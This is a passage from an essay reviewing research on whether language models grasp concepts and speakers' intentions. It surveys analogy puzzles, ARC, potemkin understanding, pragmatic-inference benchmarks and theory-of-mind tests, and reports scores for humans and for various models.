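Suppose a program has learned the prices of pieces of cheese weighing between 100 grams and a kilogram. If it predicts the price of a 600-gram piece, it interpolates, because it has learned the prices of both lighter and heavier pieces. If it predicts the price of a 40-kilogram wheel, it extrapolates, and it may go wrong if shops charge less per kilo for a whole wheel. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) similarly defines interpolation as prediction in regions that the training data support well, and extrapolation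 as prediction in regions with little or no support.

According to Millière and Buckner, the more sophisticated sceptics accept that models do more than repeat memorised examples. These sceptics think models succeed mostly by interpolating between those examples, and they point to tasks where a superficial change makes performance collapse.

Interpolation is easy to tell from extrapolation for cheese prices because weight is a single number, but sentences have no such scale. By Millière and Buckner's definition, a case is interpolation if it is similar enough to the training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity", and people can disagree about which notion is appropriate. Compared sentence by sentence, the question about the reef may resemble nothing on the web, but the web has plenty of pages about cleaner fish and plenty of exercises in finding the table row with the largest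 total. Almost any success can therefore be classed as interpolation under a loose enough standard of similarity, or as extrapolation under a strict enough one.

Millière and Buckner take a more useful distinction from cognitive science, between performance and competence. We can infer an underlying ability from a test score, but later evidence can overturn that inference. A model may pass because the answers were in its training text, or fail because the test also requires another skill, such as careful counting. Good experiments therefore change one thing at a time, and compare the effects of changes that should matter with those of changes that shouldn't.

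### Teaching GPT-3 left and right

In an early experiment of this kind, *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model trained only on text could connect a whole family of words to a small world after seeing a few of them connected. The models are long out of date, but the control is still instructive. The world was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, and a grid with the 1 on the left was labelled "left". They showed the model labelled grids for some of the words, then tested it on others, such as "right". They repeated the test with compass directions and with names for colours, represented as amounts of red, green and blue.

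The model might have remembered such grids and colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also ran the test in altered worlds. In some, they swapped opposite terms or rotated the whole space, which made every label wrong but preserved the relations between labels. If east is called north, for example, west is called south. A model that uses these relations should do as well in a rotated world as in the original. In others, they assigned the labels at random, which left no relations to use.

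The largest model, GPT-3, gave the right label for unseen concepts this often:

| Words | True world | Swapped or rotated | Random | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The scores are low even with generous scoring, which counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But GPT-3 did much worse in the random worlds under the same scoring. Rotation barely lowered its scores, so it was using something about how the words relate to one another, although not reliably. The smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing on the spatial terms and directions.

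### Stating a concept and recognising it

GPT-3 had to learn labels from examples, but later researchers asked whether models could use concepts they could already explain. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, created a test called PhysiCo covering 52 concepts from high-school physics. (A "stochastic parrot" is a system that repeats words according to how they tend to go together, without understanding them.) In the easier part, models read an encyclopedia definition with the concept's name removed and chose the concept from four options. GPT-3.5 was right 97.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4 95 per cent. Annotators also found no factual errors in the two models' own descriptions of the concepts.

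In the harder part, the models saw three pairs of coloured grids and again chose from four concepts. A pair for gravity might show an apple in a tree and then on the ground. Some grids were drawn for the test, and others came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Annotators had labelled the ARC grids with whatever concept came to mind.

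| | New grids | ARC grids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, shown images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-3.5 could therefore define gravity almost perfectly and recognise it in the new grids no better than chance.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't read the grids. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly described the objects in a sample of grids, including their shapes, colours and positions, 86.7 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate can't explain its score by themselves, though small misreadings could add up over three pairs. Further training on grids didn't help two smaller models, but they had started at about chance level and may have been too weak to benefit.

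DeepSeek-R1's uneven results suggest that its low score on the new grids partly reflects how it approached the task. It tended to look for an exact rule that would turn the first grid into the second, which suits ARC puzzles but not a loose sketch of a falling apple. Recognising a concept in a crude drawing takes some skill at guessing what the artist had in mind, as in charades, and people have had much more practice at that.

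In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) used only text to test seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

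Mancoridis and colleagues explain with a little set theory why this should worry anyone who gives models human exams. Let *X* be all the statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to the items it counts as valid and 0 to the rest, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions *S*, called a keystone, such that:

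if *f* is a human interpretation and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

If a person interprets every example in the keystone set *S* correctly, we can infer that they have the concept. That inference fails for a model whose interpretation matches the correct one, *f*\*, on *S* but differs elsewhere in a way no human's would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress a visiting ruler.

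When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still got 40 per cent of both the generation and the editing tasks wrong. The published rate for classification is 0.55, but on that scale 1 is the error rate of random guessing between two options, so the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The study didn't measure how well people do on these tasks. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but students do recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. If people who could define the 32 concepts also misclassified a quarter of the examples, a definition would be a poor test of understanding for people too.

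The self-contradictions are harder to dismiss. In a separate test, models produced an example or counterexample of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted what it had produced about 32 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, the rate was less than 2 per cent, so even then not all language models had the problem. But o3-mini did no better than average when it had to write new questions on a topic, answer them and mark its own answers.

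### Familiar puzzles with one thing changed

Analogy puzzles test whether someone can carry a relation from one set of things to another. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. Hofstadter invented these letter-string puzzles to study how people make analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types at least as well as a group of university students.

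However, the ordinary alphabet appears all over the web. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), replaced it with an invented one to test whether GPT-3 was drawing analogies or reciting memorized text, and concluded that the claims about GPT-3 might not hold up. In a larger comparison, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell shuffled between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. They also altered some digit puzzles, in which the solver fills a gap at the bottom right of a three-by-three table such as 2 2 2, 5 5 5, 6 6 _, by moving the gap.

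| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, ordinary and altered alphabets together | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Digit table, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit table, symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Digit table, gap moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original digit tables but far worse once the gap moved, even though the logic was the same. It could identify where the gap was, so it hadn't misread the layout. A likely reason is that filling a gap at the end is the same as continuing the text, which is what GPT-4 was trained to do. People also did badly on harder letter strings that combined several changes. With three changes at once, they solved 26 per cent and GPT-4 solved 19.5 per cent.

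Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to the earlier criticisms by arguing that shuffled alphabets also test counting. To find the letter two places after *k* in a made-up order, a solver must locate *k* and count from there, and models of that period were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run small programs, it used them to find the letters' positions and solved the puzzles about as well as people. It also usually explained the rule correctly.

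However, Webb and colleagues told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning, the code or both. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, so at least the simplest kind of counting wasn't the obstacle. Difficulty with counting also doesn't explain the trouble with the moved gap.

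Letter strings have little to do with what words mean. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) includes a test closer to the question about "capital", because the solver has to work out which part of a word's meaning matters. In one puzzle, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The solver must infer, without being told, that the number of symbols is the number of legs and that asterisks mark mammals, so "human" should get two asterisks.

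The best model matched people in every version of this task and beat them when a puzzle combined several properties. In a related task, the solver had to see that "kitten" is to "cat" as "puppy" is to "dog" and apply the same relation to symbols. The best models also matched people on this task, but reordering the examples or adding an irrelevant one affected the models more than it affected people. Musker and colleagues conclude that models may show one possible way of making analogies, but probably not the way people do.

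### Lasting limits or old models?

Two years later, the strongest models can solve puzzles with shuffled alphabets. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each, using Webb and colleagues' design. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.2 per cent when the letters were one step apart and 97.3 per cent when they were two steps apart. In an earlier study, people averaged 51.5 per cent on the two-step puzzles. Another 2026 model, GLM-5.3, solved only 58.7 and 29.5 per cent respectively. All the puzzles used the same shuffled alphabet, and researchers had put puzzles of this kind online years before. Some of the models may therefore have trained on them, so a new alphabet would be a better test.

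Results with pictures improved later. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) turns everyday things and physical processes into 200 grid puzzles. In one, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the amount of water has to stay the same. The solver sees a few examples and must draw the result for a new grid. Students got 58.4 per cent of their answers exactly right with one attempt at each puzzle. GPT-5.2, the best of four models from late 2025, solved 48.3 per cent with up to 12 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7.2 per cent.

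Scores on these puzzles depend on more than grasping the concept. Someone who has never heard of Kepler can solve the one based on his second law of planetary motion by noticing that a purple area keeps its size. Someone can also see that the squares represent ice and still colour one wrongly. The models ran with default settings for how long to reason, which may have held some back. Still, recognising what a puzzle represents seems to help. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always recognised the pulley and solved 67 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never recognised it and solved none.

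ARC puzzles show how quickly such scores go out of date. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 3 per cent of the second version. The third version replaces the puzzles with interactive environments, where the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that, at launch, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

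Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It also scored 95.8 per cent on the second version. Zvi Mowshowitz gives these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), he puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 per cent on the standard setup. A claim in March that language models couldn't work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment would have described the models of that spring. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two setups shows that a low score can reflect the test setup as well as the model.

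Some models still state a principle and then ignore it. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, wrote pairs of problems about the atmosphere and related subjects that differed in a single condition. In one problem of each pair the textbook formula holds, and in the other it doesn't. For example, if a small amount of carbon dioxide is added to the air, the extra warming effect is roughly proportional to the increase:

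F = S × (C − C₀)

Here C₀ is the original concentration, C the new one, and S the warming effect per unit at the start. For large increases, the effect grows more slowly:

F = S × C₀ × ln(C / C₀)

If the concentration doubles, the first formula gives S × C₀ and the second gives 0.69 times as much. With a starting concentration of 280 parts per million, the first gives 5.35 watts per square metre and the second gives the correct value, 3.71.

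Across 16 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the usual formula didn't hold. In such cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes wrote that the formula didn't apply but still gave the answer it produces. That answer made up 53 per cent of the model's wrong answers when it had written that the formula didn't apply, and 52 per cent when it had written that the formula did.

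DeepSeek V4 Flash could often apply the correct principle but hadn't produced the formula for it. This is a simpler explanation than potemkin understanding, which the failure resembles. On 17 of the topics, the model's accuracy rose from 23 to 97 per cent when it received the right formula. A warning that the usual formula was wrong helped the models very little. People who don't know the second formula can't use it either, though ideally they would say so instead of giving the first answer.

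The leading models did much better when allowed to reason before answering. On 46 problems that required noticing that the standard method fails, they scored between 97 and 99 per cent with reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 71 per cent. For the open models, reasoning didn't consistently narrow the gap. So this failure is not a permanent limit of language models, but users who choose a cheaper model or a faster setting may still run into it.

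### Do proofs bear on the meaning of words?

AI has also settled open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have been in the training text. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

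These results are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat familiar combinations. A sceptic can still call a model's new proof interpolation because it combines known techniques, as human proofs do. But if interpolation includes solving a problem that had been open for 80 years, we learn little about what a model can't do by calling its work interpolation.

It is less clear what the proofs show about words. A valid proof has to use its terms correctly, so a model that could define "unit distance" but not apply it would fail. But a system that makes many attempts can discard the ones in which it misused a term, which it can't do in a single conversation. Mathematical terms also have exact definitions that decide every case, so a proof never requires the kind of judgement needed to decide whether a friend's refrigerator can be the cheese capital of France.

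The ARC environments are also weak evidence about words, because a player can master them without using any. They show that a model can form a new rule from a few observations, as someone would have to do when learning the word "capital" from three examples. Musker and colleagues' puzzles about legs and mammals are easier than an open problem in geometry, but they are better evidence of how well models can do this with everyday words.

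### What would show that a model has a concept?

Scientists have developed methods for asking the same question about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), suggests applying those methods to machines. It also argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns highlight parts of human thought that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

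Several of the older results may show such a pattern. A person who completes number tables better than most students can usually still do so when the gap moves, and a poet who can hear that two words don't rhyme doesn't normally offer them as a rhyme. In people, the abilities to define, recognise and use a concept tend to go together, so a teacher can test one and infer the others. If "concept" means whatever holds these abilities together, a model that has some of them without the others lacks something important, however high its scores.

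Webb and colleagues give a reason to resist this conclusion. Human thinking consists of separate processes that work together, and a machine with a very different history may be good at some and bad at others. A model that counts badly may still grasp a relation. On this view, researchers should test each ability separately and not treat an unusual combination of strengths and weaknesses as proof that a concept is missing. This is fair for abilities as distinct as counting and analogy, but it is less convincing when a model rejects its own example of a rhyme, because producing and recognising a rhyme depend on the same knowledge.

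The reef question can become a test that takes both sides seriously. Here is an invented table of visits by fish:

| Site | Reef | Cleaning visits | Feeding visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorn | North | 410 | 120 |
| Pell | North | 95 | 900 |
| Tove | South | 600 | 300 |

The cleaning capital of the north reef is Dorn. A program that picks the largest number will answer Pell, and one that ignores "of the north reef" will answer Tove. The best current models would very probably get this right, so the test should go on to changes like those in the experiments. The answer should change if the cleaner fish move from Dorn to Pell, but not if Pell is renamed "Poligny" or the rows are reordered. The test should also include a case where the concept doesn't clearly apply. If Dorn and Pell had 250 cleaning visits each, a good answer would be that the north reef has no clear capital.

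The tester should also ask for a definition, then have the model invent a table in which the busiest site is not the cleaning capital, and check in a separate conversation whether the model gives the same answer about that table. If the model passed all these tests on dozens of unrelated subjects, with newly invented names each time, that would be much better evidence that it has the concept than naming Poligny. If it failed a few times, the pattern of failures would matter more than the number. A model that always ignored the area would have a slightly wrong concept of a capital, as a child might, while one that ignored it only when the table had five columns would be relying on something other than the concept.

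Millière and Buckner recommend combining such experiments with study of the model's internals. Researchers could find the features that are active when the model interprets "dance capital" and suppress them while it processes the table. If it could still find the largest number in a column but could no longer interpret "cleaning capital", it would have been using the same internal structure for New York and for the reef.

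## Do models take account of who is speaking and why?

A model could have a good concept of a capital and still send an importer to Poligny when she needs a trade fair. To choose the right place, it has to use what it knows about her. Researchers can test for this, as they do with people, by keeping the words the same and changing the speaker's knowledge, habits or aims.

People adjust to a speaker's habits. If someone asks for "the tall glass", listeners usually expect a shorter glass nearby, because otherwise there would be no reason to say "tall". *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment on inferences like this with two speakers. Listeners learned nothing unusual about one speaker, but the experimenters told them that the other had an impairment that causes language and social problems. That speaker also misnamed objects and kept adding unnecessary words. Listeners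 drew the usual inference from the ordinary speaker's words but not from the unreliable speaker's, apparently because they no longer believed the extra words had a purpose.

### Pia and Lisa

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, gave language models a similar problem in a test called Build What I Mean. The model follows written instructions for placing coloured blocks on a grid, first from one speaker and then from another. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might ask for a red stack of three blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it. People usually assume the yellow stack should also be three blocks high.

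A speaker called Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when a builder's usual assumption would fill it in correctly. Literal Lisa's instructions are also accurate, but the details she leaves out often aren't what a builder would assume. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which eight are complete and 12 leave out a detail. The usual assumption is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but only four of Lisa's. After each attempt, the builder sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn how far to trust each speaker.

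The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. They gave complete instructions nearly the highest rating, whoever the speaker was. When an instruction had a gap, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia. The difference was about 0.3 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1 came closest to the human pattern, with ratings that fell as it worked with Lisa and rose again when Pia took over. Gemini's ratings for Pia stayed lower after it had worked with Lisa, which was unusual among people.

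In the second experiment, the models could ask one question before building, and the speaker always answered correctly. A correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If *p* is the probability that the usual assumption is right, the average result for each gap is:

Building without asking: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Asking first: 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is therefore better when *p* is below 0.75. With Pia, *p* is 1, so asking wastes 5 points. With Lisa, *p* is one third, so building without asking loses 3.3 points on average, while asking gains 5. A builder that understood both speakers would ask Lisa about every gap and never ask Pia.

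The first three rows below show what different strategies would earn if the builder never misplaced a block. The models' points are calculated from their published averages.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Asks about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Never asks, always assumes | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
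| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

All three models earned less than a careful builder would have earned without considering who was speaking. Gemini asked about nearly every gap but still got about six of 40 structures wrong, so it must sometimes have made mistakes even after learning the missing detail. GPT-5.1's ratings had shown that it doubted its guesses about Lisa's instructions, yet it never asked her a question. When the researchers asked the models to compare the speakers, all three recognized that Pia was easier to follow, but they thought Lisa left out more information, when both left out the same amount.

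The comparison with humans is limited because people did only the confidence version, where they could type a question but got no reply and lost no points. Half of them, 40 people, asked at least one question. This group asked questions about 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's, so they distinguished between the speakers but also asked Pia many questions they didn't need to. We don't know how they would have behaved if asking had lost them points.

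The question-asking experiment was also small. The models asked 168 questions in total, which works out to only four sessions per model, so Claude's one extra question to Lisa could be chance. Bila and colleagues had also left out two models whose confidence never dropped when details were missing, so the results may overstate how well the models of 2025 do. The results also don't show how the stronger models released since would do.

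### What a remark implies

Most tests of pragmatic inference, which means working out what someone intends from their words and the situation, don't vary the speaker. The model reads a description of a scene and has to interpret a remark in it. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and colleagues found that models trailed people most on humour, irony and remarks that break a conversational rule to make a point. That year, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no. For example, "I have to work" means no in reply to "Are you coming to the cheese tasting?" They found that performance depended heavily on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text.

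Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, adapted both sets of questions into Chinese and added longer dialogues from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language answered the questions about the longer dialogues. These are the percentages correct:

| | English humour | English irony | English broken rules | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese broken rules |
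|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Average of eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Gemini beat the native speakers in five of the six columns, so people are no longer reliably ahead on this kind of question. Its lead was largest on humour, where the correct answer was the original punchline. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept the wording of the dialogue, so a model trained on the scripts might have recognised the joke. That would explain its irony score less well, because the researchers wrote those answers themselves.

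The models also made different kinds of mistakes from people. In the Chinese irony questions, 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15 per cent of people's. Prompting the models to think about the speaker's state of mind made literal errors less common but didn't consistently improve accuracy. Some models identified a remark as non-literal but chose the wrong non-literal meaning.

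Models also tend to read sentences with "if" literally. Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually concludes that they won't be paid unless they mow it. But "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there either way. The speaker mentions hunger because that is when the listener would want to know about the pizza. Neither conclusion follows in classical logic, where "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so if *p* is false, *q* can be either true or false.

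Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. When the lawn hadn't been mowed, people answered about 88 per cent of the time that the money hadn't been paid. When John wasn't hungry, they answered 57 per cent of the time that there was still pizza. Twelve of the models kept to the logical meaning of both kinds of sentence, and eight treated both kinds as "only if". Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer for 97 per cent of sentences like the lawn one but only 17 per cent of those like the pizza one. A model that applies one rule to both kinds doesn't take account of why the speaker mentioned the condition.

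The pizza result is harder to interpret, because 43 per cent of people's answers also differed from the expected one. The question was whether there was pizza "based on what Mary says", and a careful reader could reasonably answer that it was impossible to tell from her words. The experiment, from late 2025, is therefore stronger evidence that models failed to distinguish the two kinds of sentence than that they were wrong about the pizza.

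People sometimes communicate through silence or movement instead of words. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) includes dialogues in which one person asks for help with moving house and the other replies only "...", which is meant to be read as a refusal. On questions about silence, the models averaged 0.45, where 1 means all correct, and people scored 0.91. Both scored higher on questions about movements, such as pointing to a broken laptop, with 0.67 for models and 0.93 for people.

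The human figures come from only six students, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Many wrong answers were literal or vague descriptions that didn't identify the intention, for example correctly stating that one person had asked a question and the other hadn't responded. Showing the models a few worked examples improved their scores substantially, so they may partly have misunderstood what sort of answer the test required.

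The meaning of silence also depends on the person. Silence may well be a refusal from a friend who always replies within a minute, but it means very little from one who takes three days to answer any message. Eo and Lim's dialogues don't include this kind of information about the person, so they test whether a model knows what silence usually means.

Models can improve at these inferences with training. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare a remark with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else, as the listener does in the Rational Speech Act model. Across three tests, this training raised the average score of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, by 5.5 percentage points and brought the model within one point of the available estimates of human performance on each test.

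The comparison with other possible remarks accounted for only part of the improvement. On the questions from Hu's study, the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 73.4 per cent before the practice, 77.5 per cent after practice without the comparison, and 80.5 per cent after practice with it. The models generated their own practice problems and judged their own answers, so they must already have had much of the ability that the training brought out.

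### When people disagree about what someone means

These tests compare a model's answer with a correct one, but people don't always agree on which answer is correct. For *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 scenes containing sarcasm, forced politeness and other indirect remarks. Three students read each scene and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. In one scene, a person whose sibling keeps going out before dinner says "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again". One student chose sadness, another chose surprise and the third chose joy.

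All three students chose the same emotion for only 14 per cent of the scenes. Two agreed on 54 per cent, and all three differed on 31 per cent, where another reader picked the official answer. Measured against the official answers, the best of seven models scored 25 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

Chun and colleagues compare the model's score of 25 per cent with 54 per cent for people, but the 54 per cent is the share of scenes with a two-to-one majority rather than a score. The students matched the official answer 61 per cent of the time on average, but that figure is inflated because their own votes helped to decide the answer. The published counts also show that any two students chose the same emotion for a scene 32 per cent of the time. Someone whose vote didn't count towards the official answer would probably match it somewhat more often than that, since a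 majority is more reliable than one student. Even so, the gap between models and people is much smaller than 25 against 54 suggests.

Human disagreement doesn't fully explain the models' low scores. The students agreed most about sarcasm, where the models scored lowest, at 15 per cent. Some of the errors were also due to the format of the replies. In the basic version of the test, the researchers couldn't extract an emotion from about 12 per cent of replies and counted these as wrong.

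Some answers are better than others even when people disagree. In 38 of the 94 scenes where the students chose three different emotions, they agreed in separate ratings on whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, and nearly always rated it unpleasant. A better score would therefore compare the model's answers with the whole spread of human answers. A model that gave sadness, surprise and joy similar probabilities in the dinner scene would score well, and higher than one that was certain of sadness.

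Changing the speaker avoids some of this problem, because the test can measure how interpretations shift. Suppose the person making dinner loves cooking and has been hoping for an evening alone. People might still disagree about the emotion, but more of them should choose joy. A model that takes account of the speaker should also become more likely to choose joy.

### Learned patterns or a model of the speaker?

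A model can do well on many of these tests by learning common patterns in dialogue. For example, people often praise something sarcastically just after it has gone wrong, and an unanswered request often means a refusal. A model might instead represent the particular speaker, including what they know and want, and use that to interpret the remark. The difference matters when the visitor asks for a train to "the capital" but means Lyon, because the usual patterns point to Paris.

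Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to keep track of other people's mental states. The standard test is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket will predict that she looks there.

As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Michal Kosinski (2024) tested GPT-4 on 40 new stories of this kind, written by an assistant who didn't know the study's purpose. GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to such stories could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, answer wrongly. In the original version of one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so they believe it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent,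 GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe this. Its answer seemed to be based on the familiar plot rather than on what the person could see.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with similar changes for newer models. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Models that reasoned before answering did well on most of the altered stories.

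The models failed almost completely on two types of story. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted Adu would look on the chest. But if the flower is in plain view on the suitcase, Adu will see it as soon as he comes in. De Haan and colleagues think the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding the right answer without giving them a new kind of social reasoning. A simpler explanation, suggested by Claude's description of the task, is that it recognised the plot and stopped checking the details.

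A failure on an altered story doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, since adults fail some of them too. Success doesn't show how the model reached the answer, either. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, therefore looked inside two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, with the most detailed tests on Qwen. They compared three kinds of problem:

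- In the belief problems, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves to another street after she leaves. Where will she look for it?
- In the photograph problems, someone photographs the truck before it moves. Which street does the photograph show?
- In the code problems, a program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each case, the correct answer depends on an out-of-date record. In matching versions, the record was up to date. For example, Alice watches the truck move, or the program gives the same list a second name, so any change appears under both names.

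Sahin and colleagues used a form of activation patching and found that a group of attention heads in Qwen's middle layers registered whether the record was out of date. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the old or the current location. The middle-layer heads were largely the same for all three kinds of problem. Across the whole model, the heads' effects on the belief and code problems correlated at about 0.9.

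The researchers then changed the activity of 22 of the middle-layer heads. Compared with a change derived from the belief problems, one derived from the photograph problems shifted the model's answers about Alice slightly more, and one derived from the code problems shifted them 75 per cent as much. Transfer from belief to code was weaker. On the code problems, a change derived from the belief problems had 36 per cent of the effect of one derived from the code problems.

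The same heads also handle lists in Python, which would be surprising if the model had only memorised stories about people who leave rooms. But these models seem to use a general mechanism for distinguishing an old record from the present state of the world, rather than one reserved for reasoning about minds. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though researchers dispute how to interpret this.

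A model could in principle use the same mechanism in conversation to keep track of the visitor's belief about Lyon, which is also a record that differs from the facts. But the belief stories followed only three templates, and the researchers haven't tested whether the same heads matter in more varied ones. In an earlier study they cite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on stories that a program had selected for difficulty. If two people were mistaken about different things, the model would also have to keep track of which belief was whose.

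Build What I Mean provides some evidence about this last step. GPT-5.1 became less confident about the gaps in Lisa's instructions but not about her complete instructions, so its confidence hadn't dropped in general. Its confidence also recovered when Pia took over. The model may have represented each speaker separately, or it may have tracked how often its recent guesses were right and started over when the experimenters announced a new speaker. The results fit both explanations because each speaker appeared in a single block.

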